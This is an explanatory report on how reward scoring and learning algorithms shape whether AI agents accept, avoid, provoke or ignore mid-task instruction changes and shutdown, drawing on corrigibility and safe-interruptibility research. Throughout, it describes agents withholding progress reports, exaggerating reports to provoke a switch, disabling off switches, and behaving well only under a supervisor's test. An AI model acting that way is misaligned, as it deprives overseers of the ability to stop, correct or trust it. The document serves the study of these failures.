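An agent might also come to care about what happens after its episode ends. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers training episodes that last a month. Training can punish an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions within that month. The score can't depend on anything later, so training never directly rewards an agent for caring about the following year. Training will also discourage an agent from giving up reward within the month for the sake of something later.

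Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. An agent that has practised month-long tasks will be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to care about them. Carlsmith describes part of this view as a hazy intuition that is hard to justify. The risk is clearer when developers want results that take longer than any practical episode, such as a company's profit over the next year. They might then reward the agent's actions today according to how much profit they expect to follow. If this works, the developers will have deliberately given the agent a goal that extends beyond the episode, and they may find it hard to tell exactly which one.

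The billing agent does not need a goal that outlasts the episode to resist its user in the third hour, because the stop request arrives before the episode ends. Caring about this episode's score is enough, if stopping would lower that score. Such a goal would matter for what comes afterwards, such as whether the agent tries to avoid being retrained or replaced. Carlsmith notes that longer episodes also narrow the difference between agents with and without goals that outlast the episode. In a month-long episode, an agent that wants only a high score still has a reason to help seize control of the scoring, if doing so would raise its score before the month ends.

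## How an episode is scored when the instruction changes partway

The billing agent has a reason to avoid the message "do it another way" only if that message would lower its score. That depends on how developers score an episode in which the user changed the instruction. They can still check for the original result, leave the episode out of training, add points to make up for the score the agent lost, or check for the new result.

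Suppose a completed migration scores 1, and the user changes the instruction in 20 per cent of episodes. The agent can keep the change from arriving, perhaps by sending no progress reports until it has finished, but working without the user's answers lowers its score by 0.05, so it averages 0.95. If an episode with a change scores s, an agent that accepts changes averages 0.8 + 0.2s. Avoiding changes gives a higher average when the expected loss from a change, 0.2 × (1 − s), is more than 0.05. To remove the incentive, s must therefore be at least 0.75.

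| What developers do with an interrupted episode | Agent accepts the change | Agent avoids it | Agent reads the message and ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Discard the episode | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Compensate the agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Score the new instruction (succeeds 90% of the time) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Score the new instruction (succeeds 60% of the time) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

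### What moves the threshold

If an uninterrupted episode scores 1, a change has probability p, and avoiding it lowers the score by c, then an agent has no incentive to avoid changes as long as interrupted episodes score at least 1 − c/p. When p is 0.2 and c is only 0.01, that threshold is 0.95. If fewer than one episode in twenty included a change and c were 0.05, avoiding changes would lower the agent's average score even if interrupted episodes scored 0.

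Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved a more general result in *Corrigibility*. Their agent acts once, sees whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. For any action that makes a press less likely but lowers the agent's score, the agent prefers that action if shutting down scores below some threshold. Their formula also gives a threshold of 0.75 in the migration example. If avoidance only halved the chance of a change, the threshold would fall to 0.55, because unreliable avoidance is worth less.

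Soares and colleagues also proved that if shutting down scores too much, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. If the billing agent could guarantee a change by losing 0.05 from its score, it would gain by doing so when interrupted episodes scored more than about 1.06. Any score between 0.75 and 1.06 therefore removes the incentives both to cause a change and to prevent one. If influencing the user took only 0.01 from the agent's score, that range would shrink to between 0.95 and 1.01. More capable agents will probably find ways to influence people that lose them less score, so a fixed score that removes both incentives for one agent may not do so for its successor.

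Developers could also penalise avoidance so that it lowers the score further. If interrupted episodes scored 0, any total reduction above 0.2 would be enough to deter it. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent still gains by finding a form of influence that the penalty does not cover.

### Scoring the original instruction

If the scoring program still checks for the original result, an agent that followed the new instruction scores 0. Under this scoring, accepting changes averages 0.80 and avoiding them averages 0.95. An agent can do even better by reading the message and finishing the original migration anyway, which scores 1.

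Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the same choice as a small game. An AI can give up some reward to unplug its off-switch, and it can also ignore requests to stop. When the human wants it to stop, it does best by leaving the switch alone and ignoring the request. If it cannot ignore requests, it does best by unplugging the switch. So this scoring rule rewards disobedience when the agent can ignore a stop request, and it rewards avoidance only where users can enforce a stop, for example by closing the agent's session. Making stops enforceable without changing the score could therefore replace open disobedience with avoidance that is harder to see.

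### Discarding interrupted episodes

Developers might leave interrupted episodes out of training. The average score on the remaining episodes would be 1.00 for an agent that accepts changes and 0.95 for one that avoids them, so avoiding changes would no longer raise an agent's score.

Whether discarding episodes removes the incentive for avoidance depends on how the learning algorithm uses the remaining scores. With GRPO, the incentive goes away if developers compute the group's average from the remaining episodes only. Under a simpler algorithm that reinforces each episode in proportion to its score, a discarded episode contributes nothing, just like one that scored 0, so the incentive remains.

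Discarding interrupted episodes also hides bad behaviour that leads users to step in. Suppose a careful migration method succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is never interrupted. A reckless method succeeds half the time, and in the other half it visibly damages live data and the user stops it. Once the stopped episodes are discarded, the reckless method has an average score of 1.00 and the careful one 0.80, so training favours the reckless method.

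Nothing the agent does after the user's message affects any score, so training on this rule teaches the agent neither to ignore the message nor to follow it.

### Compensating the agent

Under utility indifference, an agent that accepts an interruption receives the reward it could have expected without one. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person before betraying anyone, but it would have no reason to if it valued its destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal. The method requires access to the AI's measure of value, but people don't need to understand which outcomes that measure ranks highly.

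Suppose an uninterrupted episode averages 1, and stopping neatly, with the database in a usable state, scores 0.3. The compensation for an interruption is the difference, 0.7. An interrupted agent that stops neatly gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so its average stays at 1 however often users interrupt it. An agent that gives up any of its score to avoid interruptions therefore averages less than 1. The agent still has a reason to stop properly, because it gets only 0.7 if it carries on.

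The compensation has to change as the agent's chance of success changes. Suppose developers fix the total reward for an interrupted episode at 0.8 because the agent expects an 80 per cent chance of success at the start. If nearly all the tests pass by the third hour and the chance rises to 99 per cent, the agent gains by avoiding interruption. If the migration goes badly and the chance falls to 20 per cent, it gains by getting someone to interrupt it.

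The point at which developers calculate the compensating score also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the AI the score it would expect once it has reached the state where a human can press the button. The AI may still have a reason to avoid that state, because it expected a higher score before getting there. If the billing agent's expected score falls to 0.5 by the time the user's message arrives, compensating it with 0.5 gives an average of 0.90, while avoiding the message still gives 0.95.

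Developers would have to estimate these expectations, and the critic in *Hista and Numca* was off by about 0.16. In the migration example, the compensating reward can be up to 0.25 too low, but if avoidance lowered the score by 0.01, it could be only 0.05 too low. Hudson points out that if the reward depends on the agent's own forecast, the agent also gains by making itself expect a high score shortly before a shutdown.

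Compensation has another fault even if every estimate is accurate. The agent's average score equals its average in uninterrupted episodes, so it can raise its score by arranging for interruptions to happen when things go badly. Discarding interrupted episodes would make it maximise the same average. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it learns the result at the same time as whether someone pressed the button. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. All the uninterrupted cases would then be heads, worth 10, and the compensation on tails would also be 10.

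An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people will press the button for it. This is the kind of precommitment Schelling described, used to influence other people.

The compensated agent also has no incentive to keep the stop button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. In the billing example, suppose the agent starts a background job that keeps copying records after the agent itself has stopped. Making the job obey the same stop command would lower the agent's score by 0.01. Without that work, stopping the agent leaves a mess and scores 0.1 instead of 0.3, but the compensation rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and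 cancels the loss, so the agent skips the work to keep the 0.01. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for the method, which are that the agent wants to preserve the switch, does not want to prevent its use, and does not want to cause its use. Simple compensation does not make the agent want to preserve the switch, and the coin example shows that it does not reliably achieve the other two aims.

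### Scoring the new instruction

Developers can also replace the check for the original result with a check for the new one. If the agent completes the new task 90 per cent of the time, accepting changes gives an average score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which is higher than the score for avoiding them. If it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, the average for accepting changes is 0.92, and avoiding them scores higher. An agent trained this way will therefore tend to accept changes when the new task is easy and avoid them when it is hard, although users may need the hard changes just as much.

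Existing benchmarks include cases close to both figures. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that a user explained over several messages. Average accuracy was 55 per cent when the user changed nothing and about 90 per cent as high, at 50 per cent, after one accepted change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) put many replaced and withdrawn requirements into each conversation. In one comparison, the average score was 0.47, about 64 per cent of the 0.73 average in equally long conversations without changes.

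Late changes are especially likely to fall below the 75 per cent threshold, because the agent has less time left and more work to undo. The check can also make it harder to pass. *StateForge* (2026), a method for producing training data for tool-using agents, compares the final state of the environment with a target set of changes and fails any attempt that leaves other changes behind. If developers updated that target after a redirection, the billing agent would have to finish the new migration and clean up the forty files it rewrote for the old one.

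Scoring the agent on the new instruction rewards it for preparing for changes, which compensation does not. Suppose that saving a clean copy of the project every hour lowers the agent's score by 0.02 but raises its success rate from 60 to 90 per cent when the instruction changes. An agent that saves copies and accepts changes averages 0.96, more than it would score by avoiding them. A compensated agent would skip the copies. Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses the button, such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody ever will.

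But an agent scored on the new instruction can gain by provoking a change. Suppose the billing agent discovers that the original migration has a 50 per cent chance of success and a likely replacement has a 90 per cent chance. If it waits, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the user switches anyway, it averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. If it can get the user to switch for a penalty of 0.05, it averages 0.85. An honest report that the migration is going badly might be enough to get the user to switch, and users would want that report, but an exaggerated report would earn the same score if it led to the same switch.

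*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that creates the condition for its own reward. The robot's job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve alcohol to people wearing them. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses a point if it asks for identification or if a rare human check finds a mistake. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because that earns 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

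Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "riggable" if the agent can affect its probability. One of their remedies replaces the event with one the agent cannot affect, such as whether a visitor would have received a wristband if a robot had checked every identity card. Developers who use a simulated user could likewise ask what change that user would have requested if the agent had reported honestly. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke say this remedy does not suit cases where people are meant to actually control the agent, because its reward would depend on a hypothetical event, not on what people did.

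Another of their remedies gives the agent an extra reward when the goal changes. This reward equals what the agent could still have expected from the old goal minus what it expects from the new one. In the 60 per cent case, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Success at the new task then brings 1.4 and failure 0.4, for an average of 1. The agent still has a reason to do the new task well, but no longer gains from avoiding or provoking the change. It also has no reason to prepare for a change, because the extra reward shrinks by as much as the preparation would gain.

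Where developers write the changes in advance, they can remove the gain from avoidance more directly by scoring changes that never reached the agent. Two benchmarks for web-browsing agents do this. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sends each change when the agent reaches a stage that any successful attempt must pass, such as seeing the first search results. If the agent never gets there, the requirements in that change count as unmet. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compares interrupted agents with agents that never receive the update but are still judged by the user's final wishes. Under this rule, the billing agent that avoids changes would score 0.95 in the 80 per cent of episodes with no planned change and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.76. Accepting changes would score higher even if the agent succeeded at the new task only 60 per cent of the time. Developers can't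 apply this rule to real users, because nobody knows what changes those users would have asked for.

### When a policy would learn avoidance

An agent may not learn to avoid changes of instruction even if the scoring rule favours doing so. Either the changes have to occur in training, or the agent has to foresee them from what it already knows about users and avoid them because of goals it picked up elsewhere. Some learning algorithms also ignore the effect of an override on the score, which weakens the pressure to avoid changes even when they occur in training.

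To learn to avoid changes, an agent must also be able to affect whether they arrive. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) test coding agents with scripted messages that arrive each time the agent submits its work. An agent can delay the next message by not submitting, but it cannot finish the task that way. Training in this set-up could reward an agent for ignoring the messages, but the agent would have little opportunity to avoid them. In the simulation in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), by contrast, the user's wishes change right after the agent first follows up with information the user asked for. If developers scored the agent on the original request in that simulation, it could learn to avoid the change by not following up.

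Finally, the agent has to try avoidance during training. Suppose it holds back its progress report in 1 per cent of attempts. Only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include such a case, and the user would have changed the instruction in only a fifth of those cases. Training could therefore take a long time to reflect the difference, as with an agent that rarely switches plans.

### How training with simulated users sets the goal

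Tack and colleagues write that developers still mostly train and test language models on tasks stated in full in a single message. Some developers now have a second language model play the user during reinforcement learning. *UserRL* (2025) provides standard training environments of this kind, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users ranging from cooperative customers to vague or emotional ones.

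In most of this work, the simulated user reveals a fixed goal bit by bit. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play shop and airline customers for up to 30 turns, and scored the agent 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that benchmarks for tool-using agents usually give the simulated user the full task, so developers can set the final check before the conversation starts. The agent has a reason to listen, because the user knows things that affect the score, but it isn't taught to give up work that the user no longer wants.

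Other systems also fix the goal in advance. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the model that judges each attempt receives a description of the user's ultimate goal and a list of expected tool calls. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a prompt that sets the goals at the first step, requires that they remain for the whole episode and forbids new ones unless they are later steps already in the task description. If a user redirected the agent mid-episode, it would still be scored on the original goal under these instructions.

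One training method directly penalises the agent when the user changes their mind. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated customer label each of the customer's replies with a hidden category. The agent's preceding actions got +1 if the customer confirmed a proposal or supplied requested information, and −1 if the customer asked for clarification, challenged the agent or changed their mind. GRPO then compared these scores across attempts at the same point in the conversation and added the result, at half weight, to the advantage from the final outcome.

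Suppose one customer in a group of eight changes their mind and the other seven reply positively. The actions before the change get a penalty of about 1.32. If two of the eight attempts succeed, including this one, the attempt's advantage is about +1.73, so the penalty cancels most of the reinforcement for those actions. The researchers acknowledge that a customer's change of mind may have nothing to do with what the agent did.

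They also counted each kind of reply in a training run with about 154,000 replies. Changes of mind made up 1.95 per cent of replies in the first third of training and 2.04 per cent in the last third, or roughly one for every five conversations, about as often as in the migration example. Over the same period, requests for clarification fell from 5.3 to about 3 per cent, and challenges from 3.1 to 2.4 per cent. The agent learned to cause fewer clarification requests and challenges but not to prevent changes of mind, probably because the simulated customer's instructions described a change of mind as a rare discovery of a different need, which the agent could do little to affect. If customers had reacted to bad news in progress reports, the same penalty could have taught the agent to withhold the news.

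A few methods from autumn 2026 update the goal. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves a version of the agent's work after each successful turn. When the user changes a requirement, a small model works out what the user now wants and which saved version to continue from. The researchers train this model with a reward for meeting the requirements in force at the end and a second reward from a judge, based partly on whether the model dropped withdrawn requirements. In one set-up, adding the trained model raised accuracy on database questions from 53 to 64 per cent. But the researchers did not train the agent that does the work, so the reward could not affect how that agent behaves before a requirement changes.

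Chen and colleagues train a model to follow changes by moving its word choices towards those of a frozen copy of itself, without scoring its final answers. The frozen copy, called the teacher, receives only the complete task as it stands after the user's decision, while the model being trained, the student, receives the whole conversation. The teacher gets the revised task if the user accepts a proposed change and the original if the user rejects it, so the student can't do well simply by following whatever the user mentioned last. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points across four models.

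The researchers kept only tasks for which the teacher could solve both versions. This excludes changes from a feasible task to one the model can't do, where scoring the new instruction most strongly rewards avoiding the change. It also means the student never practises accepting a change to a task it will probably fail. The conversations are scripted, so the user's decision arrives whatever the student writes, and the student can't learn to influence it.

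## Which learning algorithms learn to avoid interruption

When someone overrides an agent and it loses reward, some learning algorithms attribute part of the loss to the earlier step that led to the override, while others leave the value of that step unchanged. Two agents can therefore receive the same rewards and differ in whether they learn to avoid steps that lead to an override.

### A robot that people carry in from the rain

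*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Its owners prefer that it carry boxes, but it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip is a single attempt, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

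Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. A rule I(h) determines whether an interruption can begin after history h, θ is the probability that it then does, and a substitute policy πᴵᴺᵀ takes over, for example by walking the robot back inside. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability of action a is

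θI(h) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a | h)

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. For every rule I for when to interrupt and every substitute policy, this must hold under some schedule that raises θ, the probability that a called-for interruption happens, towards 1. θ can't start at 1, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn what reward it gets for carrying boxes.

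The definition rules out a bias in what the agent learns, but it does not make the agent protect the mechanism for interrupting it. If the shortest route to the boxes ran over a button that disabled that mechanism, a safely interruptible robot would step on the button. The robot also would not prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, such as an hour at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to put its work in order first.

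### One override, two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, both algorithms move the entry a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, based on the reward r and the next state s′:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

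Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, the maximum covers every action available in the next state, whereas in Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually carries out next.

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back in is worth 0, and that γ is 1. When it rains, the override makes the robot go back in. Q-learning then updates the entry for going back in, and the entry for carrying stays at 1. It values going outside at the higher of the two entries, which is 1, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, which was carrying half the time and going back in the other half. Going outside is then worth 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

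Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe-Sarsa, differs from Sarsa only in that it draws a′ from the robot's own policy, even when an override made the robot do something else. If the robot would have carried a box under that policy, going outside gets a value of 1, as in Q-learning.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible if there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action. It shows that Sarsa is not, using an example with two states in which a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed (γ = 0.5). The agent can stay in the first state and collect 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8 in total. Or it can collect 1 at every step by also visiting the second state, where people may force it to take an action worth 0. This second option is worth 2 without interruptions, but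 no more than 1.75 if interruptions are at least 50 per cent likely in the second state. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions only if the program records the action the robot actually took. If the program instead recorded the zero for a rainy trip under carrying, because the robot had tried to carry, then carrying would average 0.5 and the Q-learning robot would stay indoors too.

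Orseau and Armstrong proved that a weaker form of safe interruptibility is possible even for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Their result is a counterexample to some writers' earlier argument that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. No computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that the ability to learn does not by itself make an agent avoid interruption.

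### When the agent does something other than what it chose

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts these results into a more general framework. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can represent a human override, a filter that blocks dangerous commands or a worn-out motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests an agent in one situation before letting it act in another.

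Without overrides, the common objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they can lead to different ones.

An algorithm that maximises total reward tries out whole policies and keeps those that score well. Evolution strategies do this by repeatedly making random changes to a policy. The score includes every effect of the overrides, so the algorithm favours policies that avoid overrides which lower it. A policy can avoid them by staying away from places where they happen, or by changing the behaviour that triggers them.

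Q-learning aims to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of an action to its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. P_A does not appear in that equation. Langlois and Everitt proved that the equation's solution is the policy that would be best without overrides, whatever the overrides are and even if they depend on the policy.

Ordinary Sarsa, called Empirical Sarsa in the paper, learns values from the actions that the agent carries out, so these values include the effect of later overrides. But when the agent picks the action with the highest value, it assumes that it will carry out that action, so it ignores any override of the present choice. Sometimes no policy can meet the goal of always choosing the highest-valued action. In one example, an override occurs only if the policy is certain to choose a particular action, and that action has the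 highest value only while the policy is not certain to choose it.

Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa uses the same rule as Safe-Sarsa and has the same solution as Q-learning. It is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows, but it still ignores overrides. This corrects researchers' earlier explanation that Sarsa and Q-learning differ because Sarsa is on-policy, while Q-learning can learn about a policy other than the one it follows.

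One of their experiments shows how far the objectives can diverge. An agent chooses between a simulation and the real task, but one time in ten it gets the one it didn't choose. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3.

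| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was testing it. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor catches them every time and so learns that the reward is flawed.

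They also used causal diagrams to classify the ways an algorithm might avoid overrides. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warned in *Discovering Agents* that this kind of analysis is reliable only under an extra assumption about which parts of a system respond to one another. They redrew the diagram to make clear that the agent does not observe an override before it decides. The proofs about what each algorithm learns do not depend on the diagrams.

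### The off switch and the whisky

The best-known test of these differences is the Off-Switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal in a small grid and loses 1 point for every step. On the way it has to enter a cell that stops it half the time. A stopped agent stays there, still losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the off switch, but reaching the button takes extra steps.

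According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing stops the agent, while the route over the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. A stopped episode scores −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. An agent that takes interruptions into account should therefore press the button, while one that ignores them should take the direct route because it is four steps shorter.

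Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents on the task. A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. The researchers had to change Rainbow's code, though, so that when the off switch turned the agent's "left" into "up", the program updated the value of "up" rather than "left". The robot example involved the same choice about which action to record.

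Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with simpler agents. As the theory predicts, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. The main text gives 100 million training steps and the plots show 15 runs per algorithm, but the appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million steps. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable than the others. Its probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and some runs alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably because they used a fixed learning rate for this task, whereas their proof assumes a rate that shrinks over time.

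Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which appears in Whisky-Gold, another task from Leike and colleagues. The agent can collect 5 points by walking through a flask of whisky on its way to gold worth 50, but after that 90 per cent of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and made the random moves tend away from the gold. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy walked around it. These results were the reverse of those for the off switch.

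| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, and the corridor as if nothing would stop the agent there. In both cases the agent carries out a different action from the one it chose, and the algorithm can't distinguish a supervisor's decision from damage the agent has done to itself. Q-learning would behave well in both tasks if a developer recorded drunken moves as consequences of the action the agent chose, and human overrides as replacements for that action. But the developer has to sort the two kinds of event in advance, and this works only if the change of action depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state.

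An agent that ignores overrides also loses the information they give about the task. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. Robotics researchers often assume the opposite and train robots to avoid interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give an example of how this can go wrong, in which a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An existing method that trains only on avoiding such stops taught the craft to stay away from the ground altogether. Their own method also keeps the policy close to an earlier version that had already learned something about landing, and the craft landed successfully.

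### Policy gradients and language models

Developers train language-model agents with methods descended from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, rather than with tables of values. REINFORCE makes each action more or less probable according to the return that followed it, and GRPO keeps this step. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients, the family that includes REINFORCE, among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though they add that a simple modification sometimes helps. Their result for A2C, another policy-gradient method, fits that classification.

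Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only in an additional experiment, where an agent picks one of three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The override tends to select options that the agent's policy makes improbable. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the best option, so the override usually gave them one of the others, and they averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the options worth 1 and 0, so the override usually gave it the worst one, and it averaged −0.54, the lowest score. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from every other algorithm in their paper, but they leave a precise account to later work.

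REINFORCE has trouble here because its update follows the slope of the average reward only if the agent's actions come from its own policy. In this experiment, the actions come from an override that changes with the policy, and the update doesn't account for that change.

Overrides that depend only on the situation are easier to analyse. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the policy gradient for the case where a fixed substitute policy takes over completely in certain states. Steps taken under the substitute policy contribute nothing to the update, so the agent learns only from its own steps.

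That does not protect the steps before the override. In the warehouse, the robot chose to go outside, and its return was then 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain. The average is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for sorting, so the update makes going outside less probable. Since the override doesn't change with the policy, the update follows the slope of the reward the robot actually gets, interruptions included. In this case, a policy gradient pushes the policy in the same direction as the evolution strategy does, away from Q-learning's solution.

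Language-model training works similarly. If the user stops the billing agent in the third hour and the attempt scores 0, everything the agent wrote earlier gets that score, including the progress report that led the user to step in. Leaving the interruption out of the update would not remove the pressure to withhold the report.

No experiment described here has tested this directly by training a language model on the Off-Switch task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and trained models on four of them with GRPO, but they gave the Off-Switch task only to models that had not been trained on it. One of these, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored close to the maximum for accepting interruption, but only by accident. In its written reasoning, it mistook the "I" marking the interruption cell for an object to collect,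 and after being stopped it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

In the tasks they did use for training, models often settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never found a better one. Crediting individual steps more precisely did not help, because the models had not tried the better strategy. A model could likewise leave an off switch alone only because it never stepped on the button during training. Its behavior would then be weak evidence of what it would do once it discovered what the button does.

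### A stop message is an ordinary event

Safe interruptibility concerns overrides that replace the agent's action. When a user writes "stop", the message instead becomes part of the agent's history, and the agent chooses how to respond, as it would to an error message from a tool.

Even Q-learning can learn to ignore a message that changes the plan. Whether it learns to carry on or to obey the message depends only on whether the developers score the original instruction or the new one.

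Suppose the developers score the agent on the original instruction, but the user can enforce the request by closing the session. What Q-learning learns then depends on how the training program records the closure, even though the user does the same thing in each case. If the program records the closed session as the result of the agent's last action, every action after the message leads to a score of 0. Q-learning then gives a low value to any state in which the message has arrived, and it learns to keep the message from arriving. If the program records the closure as a replacement for the agent's action, Q-learning ignores it and gives carrying on the value it would have if the session stayed open.

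An agent that remembers an override can also observe it after the fact. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policy keeps a running memory. While a supervisor steers, the policy's proposed actions have no effect, but its memory continues to update on the supervisor's flight path. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide with other aircraft. The best of three designs that signal the interruption to the policy cut these later collisions by 74 per cent.

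A language-model agent keeps a much more explicit record. If a supervisor replaces one of its commands, the replacement and its result usually stay in the history, where the agent can read them and work out that someone stepped in. Its next action is then a response to the interruption, and training can reinforce that response like any other.

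## Backtracking and self-correction in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train many of these models with outcome-based reward on mathematics and coding problems. If models learned to follow fixed sequences of actions from such reward, they would rarely change approach in their written working. Researchers can check this by counting the changes.

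### Re-checking without a reward for it

DeepSeek released an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. According to its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used GRPO to train a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to reason at length, on problems with checkable answers. The training rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format, but not for checking its work or changing its approach. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers became much longer.

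The model also began to reconsider its own work. DeepSeek counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first but surged after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots, and after several lines of algebra it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, exactly as it did the first time. The printed example ends before the answer, so we can't tell whether backtracking helped.

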